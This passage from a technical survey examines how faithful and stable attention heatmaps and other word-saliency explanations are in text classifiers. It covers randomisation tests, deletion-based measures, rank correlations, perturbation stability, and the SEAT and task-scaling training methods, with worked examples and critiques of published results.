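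They compared the top quarter of the tokens in up to 1,000 texts per dataset, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in at least one. The table gives the averages over the 16 combinations, in per cent. Two random selections would score about 14 per cent.

| | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 68 | 69 |
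| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 29 |

With the gradient methods, a trained model's highlights resembled an untrained model's about as closely as they resembled its trained twin's. In a financial headline about a fall in Nokia's share price, the trained and untrained models had the same top eight tokens, including "down", "nokia" and two punctuation marks. Kernel SHAP, a removal method, did distinguish trained from untrained models. Its average of 29 per cent drops to 25 without one outlier, RoBERTa on IMDB, at 85 per cent. Kernel SHAP's result fits *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), in which removal methods reliably passed cascading randomisation on images and tabular data.

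The two text studies probably disagree because they turned gradients into word scores differently. Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up signed products, while Zafar and colleagues took the gradient's length. In the one-layer classifier with its attention weights held fixed, gradient length ranks the words in the same order as attention, whatever the output vector. A deep encoder is more complicated, but it too will make the output respond more strongly to some positions than to others, whatever the output layers do. Gradient length partly measures this, and the encoder in the "untrained" models still had all its learned parameters. So we can conclude from the 69 per cent that gradient length depends little on the output layers, but not whether it depends on the encoder. Neither study randomised the attention parameters alone, which would be the most direct test of whether a method can detect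 errors in them.

The comparison between the two trained models is easier to interpret. The models gave the same label to between 88 and 98 per cent of the texts, depending on the combination, and Zafar and colleagues compared highlights only where the labels agreed. A similarity of 68 per cent means that the models shared about four-fifths of their top tokens, but the overlap could be much smaller for a single text. For one favourable review, the models' top six tokens had only "at" and "yarn" in common. The first model's list also included "substance" and "coloring", while the second's included "heart" and "suspense".

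Zafar and colleagues also replaced tokens with a placeholder, in order of importance, until the predicted label changed. In the untrained BERT model for SST-2, this took 26 per cent of the tokens in Kernel SHAP's order and 49 per cent in random order. They count the test as failed when an explanation of an untrained model does better than random order. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, trace such results to the placeholders, which push the encoder's states outside their range during training.

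But the result has a simpler explanation. An untrained classifier still computes an output from its input, and some tokens affect that output more than others, so a faithful method should find them. A quick label flip shows that a highlight fits the model, whether or not the model has learned anything about films. Either way, Zafar and colleagues are right that anyone who reports how fast a label flips should report the same figure for an untrained model.

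## Tests that alter the input text

Anyone who can run a classifier can change the text and compare the outputs, even without access to the attention weights or the stored parameters. To test whether highlights are faithful, researchers delete the highlighted words and check whether the prediction changes. To test whether highlights are stable, they change the text slightly and check whether the same words stay highlighted. A method that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly stable but usually unfaithful, because deleting that word would seldom affect the prediction.

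### Deleting the highlighted words, or keeping only those

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label for the text $x$, and let $x_k$ be the $k$ per cent of words with the highest saliency scores. Comprehensiveness is the drop in that probability when the highlighted words are missing, and sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words remain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, average both over a set $B$ of four highlight sizes, namely 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent:

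$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k\in B}\big[p(x) - p(x \setminus x_k)\big], \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k\in B}\big[p(x) - p(x_k)\big]$$

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency (the name is confusing, since a low value means that the words suffice).

In the review "the film was surprisingly dull", the top 20 per cent is one word. Deleting a word here means removing it, keeping the states of the other words unchanged and dividing the attention among them. The table shows both measures for the original classifier and for the faulty version in which "the" gets 0.49 of the attention. The probabilities are for the label "negative", and the last two columns are calculated from the unrounded values.

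| Classifier and highlighted word | Full text | Without the word | Word alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "dull" | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Faulty, "the" | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Faulty, "dull" | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.15 | −0.25 |

Both classifiers predict the correct label, but the measures show that the second one's attention highlights the wrong word. Deleting "the" makes the faulty classifier more confident, and "dull" scores better than "the" on both measures. Sufficiency is negative for "dull" because the word alone is stronger evidence for the correct label than the whole review, in which "film" and "surprisingly" count against that label.

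The values depend on the deletion rule, so results from different rules are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues average their results over three rules: cutting the words out, setting their attention weights to zero, and replacing them with a placeholder. With a placeholder that has an attention score of 2 and a contribution of −0.5, the comprehensiveness of "dull" in the original classifier falls from 0.28 to 0.18, and its sufficiency rises from −0.16 to 0.04.

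### Comparing attention with other saliency scores

Jain and Wallace used deletion differently. They scored each word by the size of its leave-one-out effect and checked whether the highest-scoring words also had the largest attention weights. They made the same comparison with gradient scores. Their measure was Kendall's $\tau$, which counts the pairs of words that two rankings put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$). For $T$ words without ties,

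$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{T(T-1)/2}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

For the classifiers with a recurrent encoder, the average $\tau$ ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out, and from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, depending on the dataset and the label. The lowest values were for posts about baseball, and those for IMDB reviews were about 0.30 and 0.37. Leave-one-out and gradients agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 or more on average.

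In a simpler classifier that averages the embeddings without a recurrent encoder, attention and gradients had a $\tau$ of 0.65 to 0.81 on the classification datasets. Some of this agreement arises because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients, so each word's gradient score in the simpler model includes its attention weight as a factor. With a recurrent encoder, a word also affects the output through the states of its neighbours, and the gradient score sums all these effects. The low correlations may therefore come partly from the encoder mixing information between words, and not only from misplaced attention.

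*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) points out that Kendall's $\tau$ can mislead because the order of the least important words adds a lot of noise. Suppose two methods rank the top four words of a 20-word text identically and order the other 16 independently. Of the 190 pairs, 70 include a top word and agree, while the other 120 cancel out on average, so $\tau$ is about 0.37, the same as the IMDB figure for gradients. Reversing the order of the top four in one ranking would lower $\tau$ by only 0.06. An average of 0.37 could therefore come from identical highlights or from quite different ones.

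A more basic question is what agreement could prove. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared attention with five newer methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares each unit's activation with its value on a baseline text) and two approximations to SHAP. They trained a recurrent classifier and the transformer DistilBERT on two sentiment datasets and three sets of sentence pairs, and scored 500 test texts from each. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout. The table shows the average $\tau$, excluding pairs in which one method is a variant of the other.

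| | Recurrent classifier | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| The other methods among themselves | 0.43 | 0.11 |

For DistilBERT, attention agreed with the other methods slightly better than those methods agreed with one another. The methods generally disagreed, but there were exceptions. For example, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a $\tau$ of 0.87 for the recurrent classifier on SST-2 sentences, but only 0.05 for DistilBERT on the same dataset.

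Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between these methods is an unsound test of faithfulness. By that test, at most one of the methods could be nearly right about DistilBERT. A ranking of words captures only part of what a model does, so several rankings may be equally faithful. For example, when two words together reveal a contradiction between two sentences, there may be no fact about which word matters more.

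An error can also go unnoticed when attention and gradient highlights agree. In the faulty classifier above, the length of the gradient with respect to the states correlates perfectly with attention when the weights are held fixed, and both methods highlight "the".

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, the longer version of their study, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) advise researchers to stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. They suggest trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition for the task. A match with intuition measures plausibility, so their earlier advice to use diagnostic tests on the model is more useful for finding errors.

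### Words that count against the label

Because attention weights have no sign, a heatmap cannot show that a word counts against the label. Liu and colleagues designed a test for this failure. It takes the word $x^*$ with the largest saliency score in absolute size, deletes it, and computes the change in the probability of the predicted label:

$$\Delta C = p(x) - p(x \setminus x^*)$$

The probability should fall if the word's saliency score is positive, making $\Delta C$ positive, and rise if the score is negative. A text counts as a violation when the saliency score and $\Delta C$ have different signs.

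In the one-layer classifier, a word's leave-one-out score is positive if the word contributes more than the average under the current attention weights, and negative if it contributes less. An attention heatmap therefore fails the polarity test exactly when the most attended word supports the predicted label less than the average word does. If the predicted label is correct, the training signal also lowers that word's attention score under the same condition. The polarity test thus detects faults that training was still correcting when it stopped, or would have corrected with a stronger signal.

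The faulty classifier that highlights "the" fails the test even though "the" contributes nothing, because deleting it frees attention for "dull". The classifier with an error that raised the score of "surprisingly" also fails. Deleting "surprisingly" raises the probability of "negative" from 60 to 79 per cent. Gradient times input passes in that classifier because it ranks "dull" first, with the correct sign.

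Liu and colleagues tested recurrent and convolutional classifiers on seven text datasets. They also tested two similar models that answer questions about images. The table gives their averages over all these tests.

| Method | Violations | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 0.060 | 0.226 |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 0.248 | 0.105 |
| Attention weight × length of the transformed input | 24.4% | 0.257 | 0.089 |
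| Gradient times input | 12.1% | 0.310 | 0.033 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 0.370 | −0.004 |
| Attention weight × its gradient | 6.9% | 0.359 | 0.018 |

The last method multiplies the weight by the gradient, as Serrano and Smith did for one of their removal orders. In the one-layer example, the product equals $a_t u_t$.

Raw attention highlighted a word that counted against the label in almost a third of cases. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to attention's lack of a sign. However, they also multiplied attention by only the sign of the gradient, and then by only its size, and the results suggest a second cause.

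| | Yelp reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% |
| × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% |
| × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% |
| × full gradient | 2% | 3% |

Multiplying by the size leaves every saliency score positive, so it can't mark any word as counting against the label. It still removed half of the violations on Yelp and three quarters on AG News, because it often ranked a different word highest. Many violations therefore occur because attention ranks the wrong word highest, and adding a sign to that word's score would not fix the highlight.

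Liu and colleagues also argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't detect these violations. This may be true for individual examples. In one of their image-question models, examples with and without violations had very similar values on the older measures. When several words count, one with the wrong sign is easy to miss. In the original example classifier, deleting "surprisingly" as well as "dull" lowers comprehensiveness only from 0.28 to 0.25. But the older measures are almost as good as violations for comparing methods. In the table of averages, comprehensiveness and violations rank the six methods in the same order except for the best two.

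The test has limits. It counts a change in probability of 0.0001 in the wrong direction as much as a change of 0.3, so when a classifier is very confident, the result may depend on tiny fluctuations. Leave-one-out passes automatically if it uses the same deletion rule as the test, because its scores are the quantities the test measures. The transformers that Liu and colleagues examined answered questions about images. In those models, raw attention was hardly better than random scores, with 45.4 per cent violations against 46.8 per cent for random scores, but text transformers may differ.

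### Small changes to the text

Stability tests compare two lists of saliency scores, $e(x)$ for the original text and $e(x')$ for a slightly altered one. Maximum sensitivity is the largest difference between them for any alteration within a fixed distance $r$:

$$S_{\max} = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|e(x') - e(x)\|$$

Here $x$ stands for the embeddings of the text. In practice, developers try a limited number of alterations and take the largest difference, which can only underestimate the true maximum. The result depends on the units of the saliency scores, so developers often divide it by the length of $e(x)$ before comparing methods.

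Top-$k$ overlap is the Jaccard similarity between the sets of the $k$ most important words before and after the change. The flip rate is the proportion of texts in which the most important word changes. Calculating the flip rate only over texts that keep their predicted label helps separate unstable highlights from unstable predictions.

Suppose "tedious" replaces "dull" in the example. It has the same contribution, −2, but an attention score of only 0.9. The output moves from −0.97 to −0.40, so the label remains "negative". The attention weights change by a vector of length 0.29, so maximum sensitivity is at least 0.29 if the replacement is within the permitted distance. The top word is now "surprisingly", which counts as a flip with an unchanged label. But the top two positions have not changed, so the top-2 overlap is 1 if "tedious" counts as the same word as "dull".

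In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used these measures to compare two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa, with four decoders, which are text-generating language models, here prompted to choose a label. They took 200 texts from each of SST-2, AG News and IMDB and altered each text in 18 ways, for a total of 64,800 evaluations across the six models. The alterations were swapped or deleted characters, synonyms, deleted words, local reordering, and translation into German and back. They computed the saliency scores with leave-one-out.

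| | Flip rate | Flip rate, label unchanged | Top-5 overlap | Label unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 | 100.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 | 96.1% |
| Llama 8B | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 | 96.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 | 96.8% |
| Llama 70B | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 | 98.5% |

The encoders almost never changed their label, but their top word changed in nearly half the cases. The decoders' flip rate was 73 per cent lower on average. Zhang and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size, since the decoders have at least 7 billion parameters and the encoders about 0.1 billion. They also warn that a stable highlight can be consistently misleading.

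The flip rate also calls for caution because its formula compares word positions. If the code does the same, deleting an early word shifts every later position and counts as a flip even when the same word is still the most important. This could explain part of the encoders' flip rate of 0.834 under word deletion. The decoders' rate of 0.198 is then surprisingly low, unless their top word was often the first word of the text. That is possible because ties go to the leftmost word. A decoder that is almost certain of its answer may produce many ties, since its probability may be nearly the same whichever word is missing. Restricting the analysis to unchanged labels does not remove this effect.

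It is also odd that RoBERTa kept its label in practically all of its 10,800 cases, since a third of them involved deleted or reordered words. A classifier that gave almost every text the same label would produce this result, and its leave-one-out scores would be mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy for any of the models, so RoBERTa may have been such a classifier.

The rates were far lower for alterations that preserve the meaning. With synonyms or back-translation, the top word changed in about 3 per cent of cases for encoders and 2 per cent for decoders. The synonym rate is low partly because some texts did not change. The number of words replaced is a percentage of the text's length, rounded down, so a 19-word sentence stays the same at the lowest setting of 5 per cent.

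Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, focused on paraphrases, replacing words with synonyms with a probability of 20 per cent. They scored the words with SHAP and measured the average cosine similarity between the scores of texts with the same label. On SST-2 test sentences, this similarity fell from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT, from 0.200 to 0.179 for RoBERTa, and from 0.0061 to 0.0047 for DistilBERT. The fall for BERT was statistically significant ($p = 0.021$).

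The measure behind these numbers compares different reviews with each other, not a review with its own paraphrase, so it does not show how far a paraphrase moves a highlight. Two negative reviews may have their decisive words in quite different places, so low similarity is to be expected even from perfect explanations. The average could stay the same even if every highlight moved, or fall if only a few did. Sakib and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust to paraphrasing than BERT's, although DistilBERT's similarity fell by 23 per cent and BERT's by 14. Their SHAP scores also do not seem to have identified the words that mattered, since masking the five highest-scoring words lowered BERT's confidence on these sentences by only 0.02, and RoBERTa's by 0.0025.

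### Adding words to a highlight

A highlight may be sufficient on its own and stop being so when a few more words of the same text reappear. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, call a highlight stable if this seldom happens. Start with a text in which only the highlighted words $\alpha$ are visible, and let $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ be all the sets of words that contain the highlight and at most $r$ others. Soft stability is measured by the stability rate

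$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[\text{label}(x_{\alpha'}) = \text{label}(x_\alpha)\big]$$

where every set in $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ is equally likely and $x_\alpha$ is the text with all words outside $\alpha$ masked. (This $\tau_r$ has nothing to do with Kendall's $\tau$.) An older, stricter definition, hard stability, requires the label to remain the same for every such set.

Testing all the sets is impossible for long texts, but a random sample is enough. To estimate the rate to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, one needs

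$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

altered texts. For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 90 per cent, that is 150, whatever the length of the text. The method needs only the classifier's labels.

In the original example classifier, "dull" has a stability rate of 1 for every $r$, because no combination of the other words can outweigh it. The highlight "surprisingly" has a rate of 0.8 for $r = 1$, because "dull" is the only one of the four other words that changes the label when added. With $r = 4$, the rate drops to 0.5. "Surprisingly" alone gives the label "positive", while the full review is "negative". The rate compares enlarged highlights with the original highlight, not with the full text, so a highlight can be quite stable even if its label differs from that of the full text. A developer would therefore have to check the label of the highlighted words first.

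Jin and colleagues measured stability rates for RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets, treating the top quarter of tokens as the highlight. For image classifiers, LIME and SHAP gave clearly more stable selections than gradient methods, and all methods beat random selection. For RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart, which makes the measure less useful for choosing between text highlights.

### Texts unlike the training data

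As with altered hidden states, the main objection to deletion tests is that the prediction may change because the input is unfamiliar, not because the deleted word was important. Training data made up of complete reviews contains few fragments like "the film was surprisingly" or sentences that are mostly placeholders.

The placeholder itself can distort the result. If it contributes −0.5, as before, a text made entirely of placeholders has an output of −0.5, and the classifier labels it "negative". Replacing more and more words in a positive review will therefore eventually reverse its label, even if each word has little influence. A negative review may keep its label when its words are replaced. Comprehensiveness would then look higher for positive reviews, although the difference would come from the placeholder. Crothers and colleagues found that placeholders push the encoder's states outside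 their usual range, which suggests that this problem also occurs in trained transformers.

Further evidence comes from an experiment on image classifiers by Hooker and colleagues, which Neely and colleagues cite in *Order in the Court*. Hooker and colleagues removed the parts of the input that a method scored highest, then retrained the model on the reduced inputs so that they were no longer unfamiliar to it. Gradient-based rankings did no better than random ones. But retraining produces a different model. If a review contains both "dull" and "tedious" and the original model used only "dull", the retrained model can learn to use "tedious" once "dull" is removed, and its accuracy will not show that "dull" mattered to the original.

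Comparing the deletion of highlighted words with the deletion of random ones helps separate the effect of losing those words from the effect of making the text odd. In Liu and colleagues' table, deleting random words lowered confidence by 0.060 and deleting the most attended words lowered it by 0.248. Both kinds of text are missing the same number of words, so general oddness can't easily explain the gap. It could still explain part of it if losing adjectives makes a text stranger than losing articles does. Liu and colleagues also use three deletion rules, which is a related safeguard because each rule is unnatural in its own way. Cutting words out breaks the grammar, and replacing them with a placeholder may have its own effect. Setting their attention weights to zero lets the encoder process the complete text, but the states of neighbouring words can then retain evidence from the deleted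 word. Liu and colleagues average the three results, which hides any disagreement between them that would have been a useful warning.

Some models also handle masked text better than others. Jin and colleagues averaged a classifier's predictions over 64 copies of each input, each with half of the features randomly masked. Accuracy declined more gradually for the transformers, including RoBERTa, than for other networks. They suggest this is because transformer training already includes random masking. However, these figures come from averaged predictions, while a deletion test usually relies on one altered text at a time.

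Another reply is to disturb a word without removing it. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, add random noise to the embedding of one word at a time. For each word $i$, their method searches for the largest noise level $k_i$ at which the model still makes its original prediction. It then takes the smallest of these levels, $k_{\min}$, and applies it to each word in turn. With $n$ for the noise vector, the saliency score is the resulting loss of probability:

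$$e_i = p(x) - p(x \text{ with } x_i + k_{\min}\, n)$$

Every word receives the same moderate amount of noise, so the scores are comparable and no altered input is damaged enough to change the prediction.

Noiser, a method for scoring word saliency, was tested on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using three next-word prediction tasks. The faithfulness score combines softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly mask parts of each word's embedding in proportion to the word's saliency score. It is the logarithm of the result relative to a random baseline, so a score of 0 means no better than random. On prompts about well-known facts, Noiser averaged 1.81, the best of nine other methods averaged 0.59, and last-layer attention averaged −0.04.

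These results are promising but do not fully answer the objection. A model can keep its prediction on a very strange input, so the limit on the noise does not guarantee that the input resembles the training data. Embeddings that are partly masked or have added noise don't correspond to any word. The faithfulness score also disturbs embeddings in much the same way as Noiser does, so it may favour Noiser over methods that delete whole words.

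In text classification, the search for $k_i$ may also have no natural upper limit for some words. A next-word predictor chooses among thousands of words, so enough noise will usually change its choice, but a review classifier with two labels may keep its label however much noise one word receives. Labels often stayed the same in this way when Serrano and Smith erased single positions. If no amount of noise in any single word changed a review's label, $k_{\min}$ would be undefined.

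## Training methods that stabilise attention

A developer may prefer to train a classifier to produce better highlights rather than rely on tests to expose misleading ones. Weight averaging makes models trained with different seeds more similar, sparsemax and the shortcut remedies can move attention off irrelevant words, and larger value vectors can make a transformer's attention weights unique. Two further methods change the attention step itself. SEAT (Stable and Explainable Attention) replaces the attention weights with a version meant to resist disturbance, and task scaling multiplies the weights by a learned factor for each word.

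### A replacement for the attention weights

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, start from an ordinary classifier with attention weights $a$ and look for a replacement $a^*$. Let $y(a)$ be the label probabilities that the classifier computes for a text with the weights $a$. For every text, the replacement has to meet three conditions:

- **Similar predictions:** $D_1(y(a^*), y(a)) \le \gamma$
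- **Overlapping top words:** $V_k(a^*, a) \ge \beta$
- **Stability:** $D_2(y(a^*), y(a^*+\delta)) \le \alpha$ for every disturbance $\delta$ of length $R$ or less

$D_1$ and $D_2$ measure how far apart two predictions are, and $V_k$ is the proportion of the $k$ most attended words that the two patterns have in common.

The stability condition limits how much the prediction changes when the attention weights change, but it doesn't require the weights to stay the same when the text or the seed changes. Hu and colleagues expect the condition to keep the weights the same in those cases too, because they treat the effect of a new seed or a noisy embedding as noise added to the attention.

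That step is doubtful because, in the one-layer classifier, a disturbance $\delta$ moves the output by $\sum_t \delta_t u_t$, whatever the weights are. The prediction becomes more stable only if the contributions $u_t$ shrink, or if the classifier is so confident that its probabilities barely respond. But Jain and Wallace could rearrange the weights most freely in classifiers whose predictions barely respond to attention. Taken to the extreme, the stability condition would make the heatmap irrelevant to the prediction.

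### How the training works

The overlap $V_k$ changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't use it. Hu and colleagues substitute a loss that compares the weights of the top words. If $S$ and $S^*$ are the sets of the $k$ most attended words under $a$ and $a^*$,

$$L_k(a, a^*) = \frac{1}{2k}\Big(\sum_{t\in S}|a_t-a^*_t| + \sum_{t\in S^*}|a_t-a^*_t|\Big)$$

The complete objective is

$$\min_{a^*}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_1(y(a^*),y(a)) + \lambda_2 L_k(a,a^*) + \lambda_1 \max_{\|\delta\|\le R} D_2(y(a^*),y(a^*+\delta))\Big]$$

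Training alternates between two steps. An inner loop searches for the most damaging disturbance $\delta$ by moving it in the direction that changes the prediction most and shortening it whenever its length exceeds $R$. An outer step then changes $a^*$ to lower the whole objective for that $\delta$.

The experiments used $k = 7$, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 1{,}000$, so the top-word term dominates the objective. Moving 0.1 of the attention from one top word to another adds about 29 to the objective, whereas changing a confident prediction to a 50/50 one adds about 0.7. SEAT therefore has to copy the ordinary weights of the top words almost exactly. The overlap reached 93 per cent on the Treebank and on Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film-review sentences.

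### A stable highlight on the wrong word

Copying the ordinary attention is harmless only if that attention was right. In the review "the film was surprisingly dull", the faulty classifier gives "surprisingly" 0.52 of the attention and "dull" 0.32. An exact copy of these weights meets the first two conditions perfectly. With $R = 0.1$, the worst disturbance moves the output by 0.20 and the probability of "negative" by about 5 percentage points. The same disturbance moves that probability by about 4 points in the original classifier, which highlights "dull".

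The stability condition hardly distinguishes the fair highlight from the misleading one. With a limit of 6 points, both patterns qualify as SEAT, even though deleting "surprisingly" makes the faulty classifier more certain of its label.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless say that SEAT's greater stability indicates "a more faithful explanation". Faithfulness needs its own evidence, such as a deletion test.

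### SEAT's results

Hu and colleagues tested a simple recurrent network, a bidirectional LSTM and BERT on four datasets, two of film-review sentences and two covering emotion recognition and hate speech on Twitter. To test stability, they added random noise to one token's embedding and measured how far the attention moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD, at most 0.69). The table gives the results for BERT with ordinary attention at the weakest and strongest noise levels, 0.001 and 0.05, and the F1 scores of both versions.

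| | JSD, ordinary, weak noise | JSD, ordinary, strong noise | F1, ordinary | F1, SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.024 | 0.193 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Treebank | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.912 | 0.907 |
| Hate speech | 0.036 | 0.193 | 0.493 | 0.545 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.845 | 0.841 |

SEAT's JSD was never above 0.00003 in these tests, and its F1 score was at most 0.008 below that of ordinary attention. The F1 scores are probably a little too high for every method, because Hu and colleagues used the test set to decide when to stop training.

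The JSD values look suspiciously low. For the recurrent network on the Treebank, SEAT's JSD was 0.0000003 with weak noise and 0.00000004 with noise 50 times as strong. If the attention responded to the embeddings at all, stronger noise should have changed it more. Attention that gave every word equal weight would pass this test just as well.

Hu and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two added terms. The next table shows the JSD on the Treebank at a noise level of 0.01.

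| | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.025 | 0.140 |
| Stability term only | 0.017 | 0.114 |
| Top-word term only | 0.00000008 | 0.006 |
| Both terms | 0.00000007 | 0.0000002 |

The stability term alone hardly steadied the attention, as expected, because it concerns only the prediction. Nearly all of the improvement in the recurrent network came from copying the ordinary weights. It is unclear why this helped, since the ordinary weights are themselves unstable. SEAT may have copied weights computed from the undisturbed text, which would have given its attention a fixed target.

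The same question affects the test on random seeds. Hu and colleagues retrained the recurrent network with several seeds and plotted how far the attention moved. On three of the datasets, SEAT's distributions were narrower and closer to zero. Hu and colleagues don't say whether each run copied its own ordinary attention or all the runs copied one ordinary model. If each copied its own, the top words should have varied almost as much as before. If they all copied one model, they would have agreed because they had the same target. Hu and colleagues also give no summary figures for this test, and Bogaert and colleagues point out that simple plots describe sensitivity to the seed only qualitatively.

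A training method can make predictions more stable while making attention less stable. Hu and colleagues compared SEAT with an older method that trains on perturbed embeddings. For BERT on the Treebank with weak noise, the older method reduced the reported change in predictions from 2.6 to 0.055 but raised the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of the attention from 0.005 to 0.267.

The printed results also contain errors. By the definition given, the change in predictions should be at most 1, but some values are above 20. A separate test replaced words with synonyms, and its four JSD values for SEAT match those for the strongest embedding noise to three digits. Two different experiments are very unlikely to produce the same four numbers, so the synonym test can't count as additional evidence.

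How closely do the tests resemble the training objective? The change in predictions under noise is close to what the stability term minimises, so good results there are expected. The deletion tests are further removed. For BERT on the Treebank, comprehensiveness rose from 0.003 to 0.497 and sufficiency improved from 0.310 to 0. (For the recurrent network, comprehensiveness was as high as 6.6, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities.)

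Even the BERT result doesn't show that SEAT highlights better words. SEAT is meant to keep the words that ordinary attention ranks highest. If it did so here, the test deleted mostly the same words from both classifiers' inputs, and the large difference must come from how the deletion affected each classifier.

### The 2025 version

The original definition relied on stable predictions to keep the highlight stable. In *Towards stable and explainable attention mechanisms*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a second definition, SEAT++, meant to make the interpretation more stable under disturbance. They report that, with the same three kinds of encoder, SEAT and SEAT++ are both more stable than the alternatives and lose almost no accuracy. They again infer that the two methods are also more faithful.

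*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Transformers* (Wang, 2023) describes how the group extended its work on faithful transformers to images and graphs. Di Wang is also an author of both SEAT papers, so none of this is independent confirmation.

### Task scaling

Chrysostomou and Aletras, in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, set out to solve a different problem, the encoder's mixing of information between words. Their method gives every word in the vocabulary a factor $s_t$ that does not depend on its neighbours, and uses it in the weighted sum:

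$$c = \sum_t a_t\, s_t\, h_t, \qquad f = b + \sum_t a_t\, s_t\, u_t$$

The simplest version, called linear, learns one number per word and multiplies it by the sum of the components of the word's embedding to get the factor. A feature-wise version learns a separate number for each component, and a convolutional version passes the scaled embedding through a small filter before summing the result. "Dull" then has the same factor in every review. The factors can be negative and don't have to sum to 1.

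Suppose that in the faulty classifier, training gives "surprisingly" a factor of 0.5, "dull" a factor of 1.5, and every other word a factor of 1. The output moves from −0.41 to −0.84, so the classifier becomes more confident of the correct label. The attention weights of "surprisingly" and "dull" are still 0.52 and 0.32, so an ordinary heatmap still highlights "surprisingly". Multiplied by their factors, the weights become 0.26 and 0.48, and "dull" has the highest value.

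Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the method with LSTM, GRU (another recurrent network), convolutional and BERT encoders, and with a simple network that processes each word separately. They used Treebank sentences, IMDB reviews, tweets about drug reactions, AG News articles and hospital summaries about anaemia. They ranked words by three of Serrano and Smith's measures (attention weight, gradient, and the product of the two) but deleted the words from the text itself, so the encoder processed the shortened text.

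The next table gives the average percentages without scaling and with the linear version. Higher values are better in the first column of percentages and lower values in the second.

| Ranking and attention formula | Labels flipped by deleting the top word | Words deleted before the label flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, additive | 8.4 → 7.3 | 44 → 39 |
| Attention weight, dot-product | 5.4 → 4.3 | 60 → 52 |
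| Gradient, additive | 8.2 → 10.2 | 36 → 21 |
| Gradient, dot-product | 6.9 → 10.9 | 42 → 22 |
| Weight × gradient, additive | 11.7 → 14.0 | 32 → 17 |
| Weight × gradient, dot-product | 8.2 → 11.8 | 41 → 21 |

The ordinary heatmap gained little. Deleting its top word flipped the label less often than before, although somewhat fewer deletions were needed overall. The large gains were in the rankings that use the gradient. This is probably because the gradient with respect to $a_t$, which is $s_t u_t$, includes the new factor and the attention weight does not. A developer who adds task scaling but still colours words by attention weight would miss most of the benefit.

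The gains were largest for encoders that mix information across words. With the product ranking, the share of words deleted before the prediction flipped fell from 44 to 20 per cent for the LSTM, from 43 to 16 for the GRU and from 52 to 29 for BERT, but only from 17 to 15 for the network that processes words separately. This fits the idea that the factors compensate for mixing. The convolutional version did not help BERT, for which the share rose to 57 per cent.

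With the same ranking, the share fell on all five datasets, from 77 to 34 per cent for the drug-reaction tweets and from 33 to 23 per cent for the Treebank. On the hospital summaries, the number of words fell from about 220 to 44. When words were ranked by attention weight alone, however, the Treebank sentences needed slightly more deletions than before, 49 per cent instead of 45.

Accuracy was mostly unaffected. The worst case was BERT with dot-product attention on the Treebank, where the feature-wise version lowered the F1 score from 0.91 to 0.85. The linear version raised the F1 score from 0.68 to 0.74 for the word-by-word network with additive attention on the drug-reaction tweets.

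The factors are trained only on the classification labels, not on these tests, so the results are better evidence than a test of something the method was trained to do. But the design favours the factors to some extent, because deleting a word also deletes its factor.

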